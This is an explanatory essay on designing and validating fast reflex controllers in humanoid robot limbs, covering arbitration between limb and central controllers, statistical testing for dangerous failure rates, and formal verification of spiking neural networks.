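where K_L is the limb processor's gain and K_C the central controller's. By the condition that Bernard and Crauste give, this loop is stable for any central delay as long as K_L is at least as large as K_C. A limb processor that can both tighten and loosen would therefore start correcting the drop to 4 newtons within milliseconds. A threshold reflex that only loosens would do nothing about it, and in either case the glass may already be moving.

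### Reflexes that are right separately and wrong together

A limb processor receives signals only from its own part of the body, so it cannot predict how its reflex will affect the rest. For example, a 60 kg humanoid carrying a 20 kg box 40 cm in front of the middle of its feet stays balanced by leaning back until its own centre of mass is 20 × 40 / 60 ≈ 13 cm behind that point. If something pinches both palms, the hands open, and the legs register a jolt and stiffen to hold their position. Opening the hands frees whatever was pinching them, and stiffening the legs is a sensible response to many jolts. But if the heels reach only 10 cm behind the middle of the feet, the robot topples backwards, and the box lands on anyone standing in front.

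*Introducing Helix 02*, an announcement from the humanoid robot maker Figure, explains that lifting something changes a robot's balance and stepping forward changes its reach. Figure handles this dependence with a single fast controller for the whole body.

In an interview with EE World, Paul Golding, head of physical intelligence at Analog Devices, separates reflexes from coordination by dividing a robot's intelligence into three levels. System 0 is closest to the hardware and works in real time within strict physical limits. System 1 combines data from many sensors and handles tasks such as balance. System 2 plans slowly, for example by choosing a safe route across a factory. In this scheme, if the weight shifts inside a 20 kg bag of pet food, system 1 would coordinate both hands to keep hold of it, so neither hand would let go independently.

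Rafael Sotomayor, chief executive of the chipmaker NXP, uses a similar example to argue that intelligence has to sit in a robot's joints and arms as well as in its central processor. According to 聯合新聞網's *恩智浦半導體：實體AI關鍵不在更大模型 而是打造機器人的神經系統*, a Taiwanese news report, he described a warehouse robot that takes a knock while carrying valuable goods and has to regain its balance, adjust its grip and keep walking within tens of milliseconds. The example seems to support Golding's middle level at least as much as local control, because the legs and hands have to respond together.

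Limb processors could coordinate by sending each other messages, but then they would depend on the network again. Analog Devices' *Engineering Trust Through Physical Intelligence in Humanoids* warns that distributed intelligence "collapses" without connections that have predictable timing. Analog Devices has an interest in that conclusion, but the point is sound, because if one hand has to exchange messages with the other before opening, the exchange adds to its reaction time.

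### Who decides when limb and centre disagree

Suppose a robot is carrying a pan of hot oil past a person, and it needs a grip of at least 15 newtons to hold the pan. The handle gets hotter than the planner expected, and a heat reflex orders the hand to open. The central controller is ordering a grip of 25 newtons. The outcome depends on the arbitration rule:

| Rule | What happens to the pan | Where the rule does better |
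|---|---|---|
| The reflex always wins | The hand opens and the oil spills | A trapped finger, even if the central controller has crashed |
| The centre can suppress the reflex | The hand opens before the order to suppress arrives | A slow reflex, or a danger that the centre foresaw |
| The robot blends the commands | An equal blend gives 12.5 newtons, and the pan slips | Two small corrections for different disturbances |
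| The centre sets thresholds in advance | The hand holds on only if the centre raised the heat limit enough beforehand | Predictable tasks |

The central controller could turn off the hand's heat reflex before lifting the pan. But if the controller then crashed, or if nobody had programmed it to turn the reflex back on, the reflex would stay off.

Blending two useful commands can also cancel them out. One module in Brooks's robot added a pull towards the goal to a push away from obstacles, and moved the robot only if the combined force was large enough. If the two were nearly equal and opposite, the robot would stand still. That is reasonable for a wheeled robot, but not for a hand that has to either hold on or let go.

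Setting thresholds in advance seems the best default, because the central controller decides while it still has time. But conditions can change afterwards. If the controller raises a pressure limit to carry something heavy and a person's finger then gets caught against the handle, the reflex will respond too late or not at all. The raised limit might also stay in force after the robot has put the load down.

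Gat recommends that any memory in the fastest layer expire after a fixed time. Raised thresholds could also expire, perhaps after a second, unless the central controller renewed them. But if a renewal message got lost while the robot was carrying the pan, the hand would open. The right response depends on what is underneath the pan, and a sensor in the palm cannot detect that. Designers can reduce the harm by making the heat reflex milder than a full release, or by setting separate motor limits that apply whichever controller is in charge.

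### Where learning belongs

Golding wants the fastest level to be deterministic. EE World reports his reasoning that designers should rely less on probabilistic guesses when there is less time to decide and a mistake would have worse consequences. A planner can make some guesses because the robot can often recover from a bad plan, but a hand catching a slipping vial of blood needs a reflex.

Other designers put neural networks at this level. *NeuroVLA* has a trained spiking network there, and the Glasgow skin adapts its own hardware. Figure also calls its fastest layer System 0, but its version is a trained network. It has 10 million parameters, runs at 1 kHz and replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. Figure trained it on more than 1,000 hours of human motion, using over 200,000 simulated environments in parallel. This network controls the whole body, so it is not a limb processor, but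 it puts learning in the layer that Golding would keep deterministic.

Huo and colleagues object to the division into levels. They control a simulated snake robot with the same kind of neuron-like circuit throughout, from moving the muscles to deciding whether to turn left or right. Connections between neurons fix the order of events, and settings inside each neuron adjust when those events happen. They designed and tuned this network by hand, so a neuromorphic controller does not have to be trained.

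Some of the disagreement comes from the word "deterministic". A trained network with frozen weights on a digital chip can give exactly the same output whenever it starts from the same state and receives the same input. XMOS's *Physical AI Needs Two Kinds of Compute* sets out more useful requirements for a reflex: a guaranteed maximum response time, behaviour that engineers can verify for every possible input, and isolation, so that a fault in one task cannot delay another. A small frozen network could meet the timing and isolation requirements. Verifying its behaviour for every input is much harder, as it is for 109,504 lines of C++.

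On-chip learning is harder to reconcile with these requirements, as Gat's rule about expiring memory shows. The voltage of a leaky neuron with a time constant of 2 ms loses more than 99% of its value within 10 ms, so an odd touch soon stops affecting it, but a change that the chip has learned can last indefinitely. Golding's objection to guesswork is therefore strongest against processors that keep learning during use, and weaker against small networks that engineers have frozen and tested.

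Golding does not want to keep AI out of the hardware. In *2026*, a set of predictions for the year, he expects very small, adaptive models to run close to the sensors. Analog Devices, where he is a vice president, also built the fingertip that runs Innatera's network for recognising materials. In *New year, new AI*, Versace, another vice president at the company, describes leading work on brain-inspired systems at the sensor.

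Most of the people in this debate have something to sell. Analog Devices supplies sensors and actuators, and Golding says making the parts gives the company an advantage in making them intelligent. XMOS sells chips with predictable timing. NXP also sells processors, and *Physical AI doesn't need a bigger brain. It needs a nervous system* (Sotomayor, 2026) argues for the kind of layered design that would use them. Figure has a stake in showing that learned control works. Its main evidence is a four-minute video of a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher, and The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that the company gave no error rates or number of attempts. Without that data, outsiders cannot tell whether the network is more reliable than the code it replaced.

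## How much testing would show that a reflex is safe?

The amount of data needed depends on how rarely the reflex may fail. For reflexes that protect people, engineers express this as a dangerous failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour that leave a safety function unable to protect anyone. Robot makers commonly have to meet performance level d, the second strictest of five levels in the machinery safety standard ISO 13849-1. This level covers rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, or one every 1 to 10 million hours. At the upper limit, a fleet of 10,000 robots running day and night would have a dangerous failure about every 100 hours, though the failure would injure someone only if a person needed protection at that moment.

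Engineers usually calculate this rate from failure data for components such as sensors, relays and chips. The calculation doesn't count wrong decisions that a network makes while every component works. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe a similar gap in the related standard IEC 61508. The standard sets a reliability target for the whole safety function and recommends methods for developing the software, but it doesn't require anyone to demonstrate that the software is reliable enough. They think such demonstrations should be routine.

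### Three million hours without a failure

Suppose that dangerous failures occur independently of each other, at a constant rate of r per hour. The probability of getting through T hours without one is then

P = e^(−rT)

A test gives 95% confidence that the rate is below r if a processor failing at that rate would pass only 5% of the time. Setting P to 0.05 gives rT = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the test has to last

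T ≈ 3/r

For a failure rate r of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the required 3/r hours of testing come to 3 million, which 1,000 robots running day and night would complete in 125 days. For a rate of 10⁻⁷, they would need almost three and a half years. A single failure raises the total from 3/r to about 4.7/r if the software stays unchanged. If engineers repair the fault, testing starts again from zero with the new version.

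A limb processor running at 1 kHz makes 3.6 million decisions an hour. To stay below 10⁻⁶ dangerous decisions an hour, it has to make fewer than one dangerous decision in every 3.6 trillion.

The 95% describes how hard it is to pass the test by luck. The probability that the processor is safe also depends on what we had reason to believe before the test. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that someone who starts with no opinion and sees t hours without a failure should give even odds to a failure in the next t hours. By that reasoning, after a perfect test of 3 million hours, a fleet of 10,000 robots would have even odds of a failure within two weeks, because it would run another 3 million hours in that time.

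### What the rule assumes

The rule only holds if the test matches later use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs must be the same in both, because a rare input missing from the test could be the one that causes a failure. A robot hand will touch gloves, wet skin, rings and children's fingers, in proportions its makers can only estimate. Ladkin and Littlewood also warn about hidden influences on how software behaves. In one case, developers had assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

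A reflex can make more errors in use than in validation because conditions change. Tayeb, Dragomir and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct spatio-temporal and spectral brain patterns for different thermal stimuli perception*, built an early thermal reflex by fitting a robot arm and prosthetic hand with a skin that sorted objects into five temperature classes. Its accuracy fell from 92.6% in validation to 84% in live use, so its error rate more than doubled. They suggest this was partly because the objects' temperatures changed during long runs, and the system then confused very hot objects with hot ones. The arm took about 3 seconds to withdraw, far too slow for a reflex, but a faster processor would not have prevented this confusion.

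Test results also apply fully only while the software stays the same, and updates or on-chip learning change it. Evidence from before a change keeps some value, but perhaps not much. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) models a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions. Its assessors are 90% sure that the summer conditions are no more dangerous, yet in the paper's example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios counted for only as much as about 120 summer ones. The car itself was unchanged, and the paper leaves software changes to future work. A skin that adapts its own network, like the one from Glasgow, would raise this problem continually.

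Testers must also notice every failure. A missed reflex may leave no trace if nobody gets hurt, and a needless withdrawal can look like a successful one. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that a self-driving car may brake and nothing happen, without this showing that it had to brake. An analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened if the car had not braked.

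They also show why records should separate missed interventions from needless ones. In one of their examples, an analysis that ignored the difference required only about a thousandth as much extra failure-free evidence after a single failure as a fuller analysis did.

Failures in control software often cluster, so the assumption of independence is doubtful too. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several reasons. For example, inputs can stay in a region that the software handles badly, or one failure can corrupt the memory that the next decision uses. A hand that has packed the same boxes for months without failing may be reliable, or it may not have met a difficult object. When Salako and Muhammad allowed for this doubt, the confidence they could guarantee rose at first with failure-free testing but eventually fell towards zero.

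Ladkin and Littlewood accept software with memory if it returns to a known state between runs. A limb processor could do this by resetting its network's voltages after each contact. This might reduce performance somewhat, since *NeuroVLA*'s network did better when it kept its voltages. Resetting the voltages also would not undo on-chip learning.

### Is the target out of reach?

Two papers from the early 1990s made the classic argument that testing cannot establish very high reliability. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one such computer would wait about 10 billion hours on average, or more than a million years, to see it fail once. Testing 10,000 computers at once would shorten the wait to 114 years.

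Finding and repairing faults does not solve the problem, because frequent faults tend to appear first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each appeared only once in 5,000 years of running. In a fleet of 1,000 robots, such a fault would appear about once every five years.

The flight example is about 10,000 times stricter than 10⁻⁶ per hour, a rate that Butler and Finelli class as "moderate reliability". Running enough test hours for a limb processor would therefore be expensive but not impossible. The assumptions are probably the greater difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini later wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit, because what testers can show depends on the system and the other evidence about it.

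Other evidence can shorten the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, let an assessor begin with a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε. They then calculate the worst conclusion that is consistent with this belief. For a test without failures, their result is approximately

T ≈ ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (r − ε)

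where C is the confidence required that the rate is below r. In their example, the standard rule requires 275 million miles without a death to show that self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer needs only 69 million miles, and one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

For a limb processor with r = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁸, the formula gives about 750,000 hours of testing if prior confidence is 90%, and 5.2 million if it is 10%. The 1,000 robots would need about a month to complete the 750,000 hours.

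But the 90% needs a good justification. Conventional checks might justify it for a simple threshold circuit, and a mathematical proof could help justify it for a network. A development team's record is weaker evidence. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula that gives a team with n successes in n projects, and no other evidence, a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding on the next project. To reach 90%, a team would need to have built eight limb processors that all met the goal, and hardly any team has built that many.

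Testers can also finish the test sooner if the processor rarely has to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that their million-year test would shrink to 16 days if the system received one input a month and each trial took a tenth of a second. They do not expect this to help with real-time systems, which receive inputs continuously, but it could help with one part of a reflex's job.

Suppose a robot hand traps someone's fingers once in 1,000 hours of use (an invented figure). The rate of failed reflexes stays below 10⁻⁶ per hour if the reflex fails in fewer than one in 1,000 of these cases. By the zero-failure rule, 3,000 trials without a failure would show this with 95% confidence. At ten seconds per trial, a test rig could run them all in under nine hours.

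This is a much narrower claim than "the reflex is safe". It holds only if the trials resemble real accidents and the estimate of once in 1,000 hours is right. It also doesn't cover needless reflexes, which can occur in any of the 3.6 million cycles in an hour. If the hand only handles empty cups, letting go by mistake is harmless, so the test covers most of what matters. A hand that carries hot oil is dangerous both when it misses a reflex and when it makes a needless one, and checking for needless reflexes still requires the long test.

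Another option is to limit the number of accidents instead of the failure rate. According to Ladkin and Littlewood's summary, Bishop argues in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that outside protection and repairing each detected fault together set an upper limit on expected accidents. But this approach accepts some failures in service, which is harder to defend when a failure could break someone's fingers than when it could only break a cup.

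### Why touch is hard to cover

Even trillions of cycles sample only a tiny fraction of the inputs a spiking network could receive. Suppose a patch of skin has 16 sensors, each of which either sends a pulse or stays silent in each millisecond. A 20 ms contact then has 320 slots for a pulse, so there are 2^320, or about 10^96, possible patterns.

Most of these patterns will never occur. Littlewood and Strigini explain that testers can rarely cover a large range of software behavior by checking the extremes, because software failures come from particular combinations of events and not from too much of any one thing. The method does work in mechanical engineering, where a beam that holds two tonnes will hold one. But a hand that responds correctly to a light press and a hard one might still fail at some pressure in between.

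A spiking network's response to a contact also depends on earlier touches, so testers have to vary those touches as well as the contact itself.

Each reflex also changes the next input. If a hand loosens its grip 5 ms after contact, the pressure from then on will differ from any recording of a hand that kept squeezing. A recording can test the first decision, but it cannot show whether the hand would then settle or keep opening and closing.

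### A good average that hid weak cases

In *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (October 2026), Dikmen measured how much the timing of single pulses can matter, though in speech recognition. Dikmen froze a trained spiking network with about 3.3 million parameters, which sorted recordings of spoken words, converted into pulses, into 35 classes. For 100 chosen recordings, Dikmen tested all 725,070 ways of moving a single pulse to the 5 ms interval before or after it without changing the number of pulses.

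The network had classified 84 of the 100 original recordings correctly, and its average accuracy on the altered ones was slightly higher, at 84.54%. But for 13 of those 84, moving a single pulse was enough to produce a wrong answer. Other moves corrected existing mistakes, which offset these errors in the average.

Five recordings accounted for 93.21% of the harmful moves. Dikmen found no clear difference in vulnerability between early and late pulses. Twelve of the 13 vulnerable recordings were in the quarter where the network's confidence was lowest, so it makes sense to test borderline cases first. The other ranked in the middle for confidence, and only one of its 6,941 possible moves was harmful. Trying 100 random moves on each recording would have found, on average, fewer than eight of the 13 vulnerable recordings.

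The study also found that testing recordings in batches can change the network's answers. On the same graphics processor and with the same weights, the network gave different answers for 619 of 9,981 recordings, or 6.2%, depending on whether it processed them one at a time or in batches of 256. Part of the cause was a software layout that let recordings in the same batch influence each other. Reversing their order changed 531 answers. Developers often test in batches to save time, but a limb processor receives one contact at a time, so they could be testing something different from what the robot runs.

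These figures do not transfer directly to touch. Dikmen's changes tested the network's inputs but did not model real sensor noise, and a reflex network may be much smaller and have fewer possible answers. But a reflex could have the same kind of weakness, and an average accuracy figure would not reveal it.

### Simulation, test rigs and real contact

Faster test setups are less realistic. In a simulation, the network, the limb and whatever it touches are all software. A chip-in-the-loop rig uses the actual processor but feeds it simulated sensor signals and sends its commands to a simulated motor. In a physical contact test, the complete limb touches real objects or a dummy that measures force.

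| Test | How fast it gathers evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Millions of hours in less than a day, with enough computers | Errors in the models of skin, friction and soft tissue; faults in the real chip and wiring |
| Chip-in-the-loop rig | Usually real time, so more hours need more rigs | Worn or noisy sensors; flexing joints; differences between chips, if the rig has only one |
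| Physical contact | Seconds per contact | Rare events; combinations that nobody thought to stage; injuries that the dummy does not register |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that testing a complete system enough may be feasible where engineers can automate the tests or trust a realistic simulation. Speed is no longer the main obstacle, since the 200,000 parallel environments in which Figure trained its balance network could simulate 3 million hours in 15 hours, even if each ran no faster than real time.

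Littlewood and Strigini observe that as simulated tests get longer, the main doubts shift to the test equipment and the program that judges the results. For example, if the simulated skin never sends a false pulse, a billion hours of simulation won't test how the network handles one.

Physical tests avoid this problem but wear out the equipment. A million contacts at ten seconds each would take 116 days, and by then the skin may no longer behave as it did when new.

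A sensible sequence uses the fast tests to find faults and the slow ones to check whether the results hold on a real limb:

1. Set separate limits for missed and needless reflexes, and choose an independent sensor to detect each.
2. In simulation, look for failures instead of just counting hours. Start with borderline contacts, shift single pulses, vary the touches that came before, and let each reflex change what follows.
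3. Replay the failures and near-failures on several real chips, one contact at a time.
4. Freeze the software and run a number of physical contacts fixed in advance, in random order. For the trapped-finger example, this means at least 3,000 without a miss.
5. Install the processor in working robots with its commands recorded but not connected to the motors. This counts needless reflexes under real conditions, although it cannot show what would have happened after each one.
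6. Connect the motors in a small fleet at low speed and force, and enlarge the fleet as failure-free hours accumulate. Salako and Muhammad describe a similar staged approach for self-driving cars.

After any change to the software, the design has to go back to the second step, though the old failures remain useful as test cases. A processor that learns during use would have to return to that step after every change it made to itself, so in practice its makers would need to switch off the learning before the fourth step or keep it out of the reflex.

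## Can the behaviour of a spiking controller be proved?

Tests cover only a few of the pulse patterns that a spiking network could receive, while a mathematical proof can cover all of them. Researchers have proved properties of circuits with a handful of spiking neurons, and of spiking controllers that imitate simple feedback. Nobody seems to have published a full proof for a trained spiking network that moves a limb against real objects.

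### What a useful theorem would state

Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, explains that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, so engineers prove narrower properties of such networks. One example is robustness, meaning that a small disturbance to the input does not change the answer. A reflex is easier to define. A useful theorem for the gripping hand would extend its earlier requirement to every permitted case:

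*If the force at any fingertip exceeds 5 newtons, closing torque falls to zero within 10 ms, from every permitted starting state and for every permitted sensor signal.*

The starting state includes the voltage of every neuron as well as the position and speed of the fingers. A hand that never grips anything would satisfy this theorem, so a second theorem is needed, such as "below 4 newtons, the reflex never fires".

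Many published proofs are open-loop, meaning they cover only the network. A closed-loop proof also covers the limb, whose movement changes the network's next input. The theorem above needs a closed-loop proof because the torque depends on the motor as well as the network.

### Checking a two-neuron reflex by hand

Suppose a release neuron opens the hand, a hold neuron keeps it closed, and each inhibits the other. Yao, De Maria and De Simone (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Spiking Neural Networks with Contract-Based Verification*, study a pair connected in this way. In the simplified version here, a press on the fingertip drives the release neuron and a grip order drives the hold neuron. Every millisecond, each neuron does the following:

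1. It halves its potential and rounds down.
2. It adds 3 for its input.
3. It subtracts 3 if the other neuron fired in the previous step.
4. If the result is 4 or more, it fires and returns to 0.

A neuron can therefore have a potential of 0, 1, 2 or 3, or it can have just fired. That gives each neuron five states and the pair 25. If both start at 0, both reach 3 after one step and fire at the next, so the release neuron would pass a test that always started from rest.

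Checking all 25 states takes less work than it seems. Potentials of 0 and 1 both halve to 0, so they lead to the same behaviour, and so do 2 and 3. Calling these pairs "low" and "high" leaves nine combinations:

| Release neuron, hold neuron | After one step | Release neuron fires |
|---|---|---|
| low, low | high, high | at step 2 |
| high, high | fired, fired | at step 1 |
| fired, fired | low, low | at step 3 |
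| high, low | fired, high | at step 1 |
| fired, high | high, low | at step 2 |
| fired, low | high, low | at step 2 |
| low, high | high, fired | never |
| high, fired | low, high | never |
| low, fired | low, high | never |

The last three rows represent 8 of the 25 states. If the controller starts in any of these states, the release neuron does not fire, however long the press lasts, because the hold neuron is one step ahead and inhibits it each time it is about to fire.

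Weakening the inhibition of the release neuron from 3 to 1 fixes the problem. Repeating the check proves that the neuron then fires within three steps from all 25 states, a small example of the kind of proof the hand needs.

### Letting software check every state

Model checking automates this search. One common method turns each neuron into a timed automaton, a machine with a finite set of states, plus clocks that control when it may move between them. Channels between the automata carry the pulses. Engineers write the requirement in a formal language, and the software explores every combination of states that the network can reach. If the requirement fails, the software can usually show a sequence of events that leads to the failure.

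*Model based verification of spiking neural networks in cyber physical systems* shows how to translate any spiking neuron into timed automata. It verifies all 20 firing patterns of the Izhikevich neuron, which behaves more like a biological cell than the leaky neuron, a model that reproduces only three of these patterns. Its case studies are a standard industrial feedback controller and a controller that makes one car follow another. For these it also uses statistical verification, which samples runs of the system and so gives confidence instead of proof. *Modelling and Verifying Neuronal Archetypes in Rocq* (2025) models and verifies small neuron circuits with a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument.

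If neurons fire partly at random, the model becomes a Markov chain, which lists the probability of moving from each state to the next. Yao and colleagues use such chains to model neurons with refractory periods, a short silence after each pulse followed by a phase in which firing is less likely. The model checker PRISM took 45 ms to confirm that one neuron always falls silent after a pulse. For two neurons that inhibit each other, it took 372 ms to calculate that, with probability 1, one of them eventually stops for good while the other keeps firing. Their brain-like circuit is meant to make decisions this way, but in the gripping hand the same behaviour could be the fault in the last three rows of the table.

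### Why the states multiply

Checks on larger networks soon become impossible, because each extra neuron multiplies the number of combined states. A network of 200 neurons, about as many as Innatera's fingertip uses, with 16 voltage levels each, has

16²⁰⁰ ≈ 10²⁴¹

combined states. A computer that had checked a billion states a second since the beginning of the universe would have covered about 10²⁶. The network may never reach most of these states, and good software can handle many of them as a group, but the number shows why nobody can simply list them.

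Contracts are one way round this. A contract states what a part of the network guarantees if its inputs meet stated assumptions. In the repaired two-neuron circuit, the release neuron fires within three steps, assuming that the hold neuron never fires twice in a row. The hold neuron guarantees this because it restarts from 0 after firing and can reach only 3 in the next step. Engineers can check the two statements separately and then combine them.

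If the 200 neurons could be split into 20 groups of ten, each group would have about 10¹² states, and the same computer could check all the groups in about six hours. The hard part is finding contracts that are strong enough to be useful and that every group can satisfy. Yao and colleagues describe their progress as preliminary. They still write requirements for the whole circuit directly in PRISM's language, and leave simple templates for them to future work.

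### What abstraction saves and loses

Another remedy is quotient abstraction, which merges states that behave alike, such as "low" and "high" above. Merging those two lost nothing, but fewer states behave exactly alike when connections have many different weights. *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (Zandian Jazi, De Maria and Leturc, 2026) therefore rounds the weights first. Its tool, CogSpike, converts weights between −100 and 100 into whole numbers from −3 to 3. In a chain of neurons, this cuts the possible states per neuron from 242 to 14.

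A chain of four neurons could reach 362,289 states in the full model and 88 after rounding, but the 88 appears to leave out refractory periods. Without them, the unrounded chain had 6,917 states, so the rounding itself probably gave a 79-fold reduction. In theory, rounding gives a 90,000-fold reduction across all possible states, but the chain never reaches most of them.

Zandian Jazi and colleagues estimate that, with 2 gigabytes of memory, the rounded model can handle a chain of eight neurons with refractory periods, or more than ten without them. However, 200 neurons with 14 states each would still have about 10²²⁹ combinations. Without randomness, the unrounded chain of four neurons reached only 42 states. A digital limb processor with frozen weights has no randomness of its own, but an unpredictable sensor would bring back some of the eliminated states.

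The price of rounding is a grey zone around the threshold, in which the rounded neuron and the original can disagree. The paper gives an example of each kind of error:

- A weight of 80 exactly reaches a threshold of 80, so the original neuron fires. After rounding, the weight is 2 and the threshold is 3, so the neuron stays silent.
- Two weights of 50 fall short of a threshold of 120. After rounding, they are 2 each and the threshold is 4, so the neuron fires.

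Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the release neuron always fires. If the model used in the proof omits a pulse that the real neuron fires, it could produce a false alarm, which wastes time. An extra pulse in the model is more dangerous, because the proof could succeed for a hand that does not let go.

The grey zone extends about 100m/(2W) on each side of the threshold, where m is the number of inputs and W is the largest rounded weight. For a neuron with 16 inputs and W = 3, it extends about 267 on each side, more than two and a half times the strongest possible single input. A larger W narrows the zone but reintroduces the states that rounding removed.

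Rounding leaves one guarantee fully in place, which is that a neuron below its threshold never fires again once all input has stopped. This could help prove that a reflex ends, but not that it starts in time.

### Asking a solver for a counterexample

Engineers can check a network with a solver without listing the network's states. They describe the network in equations and inequalities, add the opposite of the property they want, and ask the solver for a solution. Any solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds. *SMT-Based Modeling and Verification of Spiking Neural Networks* did this with Z3, a widely used solver.

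Gupta, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) applied a similar method to controllers in *Configuring Safe Spiking Neural Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems through Formal Verification*. They converted five ordinary neural networks that balance pendulums or keep cars at a safe distance into spiking networks. For each one, they calculated the range of outputs the original network could produce and checked whether the spiking version could produce an output outside it.

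The proof took 3.7 seconds for a double pendulum controller with 50 hidden neurons and six time steps, and 0.07 seconds for a simpler pendulum controller with ten hidden neurons. For the other three networks, 500 random simulations were enough to show that they left their ranges at every number of time steps the group tried. More time steps generally made the spiking network more accurate but harder to analyse. For a single pendulum, finding the actual output range took 0.2 seconds with four time steps and more than an hour with 17.

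Average accuracy was again a poor guide to the worst case. With three time steps, the double-pendulum network met an accuracy target of 0.4 but left its safe range. It needed a fourth step to stay within that range.

The proofs cover the controller's output in one control cycle. Gupta and colleagues leave the pendulum's later movement to future work. The proofs also assume that every neuron starts at zero voltage. That assumption would have hidden the fault in the two-neuron reflex, because the reflex works perfectly when it starts from rest. For such a proof to apply, a limb processor would have to reset its voltages before every cycle.

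*Towards Efficient Formal Verification of Spiking Neural Network* (Seong, Kim and Ko, 2024) looks for a faster method. In its tests on handwritten digits, most solver runs on networks with 12 or more hidden neurons had not finished after 50 hours. These networks represented brighter pixels with more pulses. Using a single pulse per input, sent earlier for brighter pixels, sharply reduced the number of possible disturbances.

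They then dropped the solver and ran the network on every permitted disturbance. With 512 hidden neurons and 256 time steps, this took about five seconds per image if one pulse could move by one step, and 29 minutes if the movements could add up to two. Dikmen's 725,070 tests with shifted pulses were proofs of the same kind, each valid for one recording and one small disturbance.

Testing every combination of pulse timings could work for a small limb processor. If 16 touch sensors each send one pulse, and each pulse may arrive one step early, on time or one step late, there are 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, combinations. At 100,000 runs a second, a computer could try them all in about seven minutes. Allowing two steps either way would increase the time to about 18 days. Both figures cover only one touch from one starting state.

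Later work has extended the solver method to related designs. *Modeling and Verification of Sigma Delta Neural Networks* (2025) checks the robustness of event-driven networks that compute less when successive inputs, such as video frames, are similar.

### How uncertainty spreads

Engineers can calculate upper and lower bounds on the network's possible outputs instead of searching for one bad input. In *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation* (2022), Liang, Xu and colleagues adapted two such methods to spiking networks and called them S-IBP and S-CROWN.

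S-IBP works forwards through the network. A neuron cannot fire if its highest possible potential is below the threshold, and it must fire if its lowest possible potential is above the threshold. Otherwise, S-IBP carries both outcomes forward. S-CROWN works backwards from the output and uses two linear functions to bound each jump between silence and firing from above and below. This takes longer but usually gives tighter bounds.

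The bounds grow because each neuron carries its potential from one step to the next. Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 1 and its potential lies between 0.9 and 1.1. If it fires, its potential returns to 0. Otherwise, its potential stays between 0.9 and 1. S-IBP records only the lowest and highest values, so the range for the next step runs from 0 to 1. The range has widened from 0.2 to 1 in one step, and the uncertainty about whether the neuron fired also spreads to all its neighbours.

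The bounds also have a gap when the inputs are pulses, because engineers have to select in advance which pulses may change. To cover any three changes in the earlier example of 320 time slots, they would need to repeat the calculation for about 5.4 million selections. Liang and colleagues mainly used the bounds to train networks for image recognition, which makes failures rarer but does not rule them out. Their best result reduced errors from deliberate attacks by 37.7% but lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.7%.

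*Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that neurons close to their firing thresholds limit a network's robustness, because a small disturbance can switch them on or off. One of its remedies is to make firing probabilistic. If a limb processor still fired probabilistically in operation, a proof could give only the probability of a correct reflex. For a reflex that protects people, it seems better to train the network so that the important membrane potentials stay far from their thresholds.

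### Proofs from control theory

Control engineers start from a controller they already understand. *Emulation-based Neuromorphic Control for the Stabilization of LTI Systems* (Petri, 2025) shows how spiking neurons can imitate ordinary feedback closely enough for a stability proof to also apply to them. *Towards Design of Efficient Neuromorphic Controllers* (Scheres, Steur and Heemels, 2026) builds on this result.

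Suppose an ordinary controller multiplies an error by a gain K. The spiking version replaces it with two neurons, one for positive errors and one for negative. Each neuron adds up the error over time until the total reaches a threshold Δ, then sends a pulse of size w and starts again from zero. The average output is the same as the original controller's if

K = w/Δ

The theorem then bounds the difference that the pulses make. For the simplest loop, in which the command sets how fast the grip force changes, it works out as

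|x(t)| ≤ e^(−Kt) |x(0)| + 4w

where x is the error in the grip force. With K = 20 per second and pulses of 0.1 newtons, an initial error of 2 newtons falls below 0.5 newtons within 150 ms. This holds whatever the neurons' starting voltages are. If they start at zero, 4w becomes 2w. Smaller pulses make the grip more accurate, but the neurons have to send more of them.

This is close to the theorem needed for the hand, since it includes a time limit and covers every starting state. But the loop has no delay. With the 50 ms delay discussed earlier, a gain of 20 per second would make the loop oscillate noticeably, and the proof would no longer apply.

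The connections between neurons also matter. In a 25-second simulation of a helicopter, the original spiking design sent 1,103,666 pulses. A design with rearranged connections imitated the same feedback with 5,123 pulses and reduced the largest error from 0.70 to 0.49. Scheres and colleagues consider only linear systems and controllers without memory, and leave controllers with memory as an open question. Their theorem also does not cover a network like *NeuroVLA*'s, which learned from demonstrations and has no simple feedback rule to imitate.

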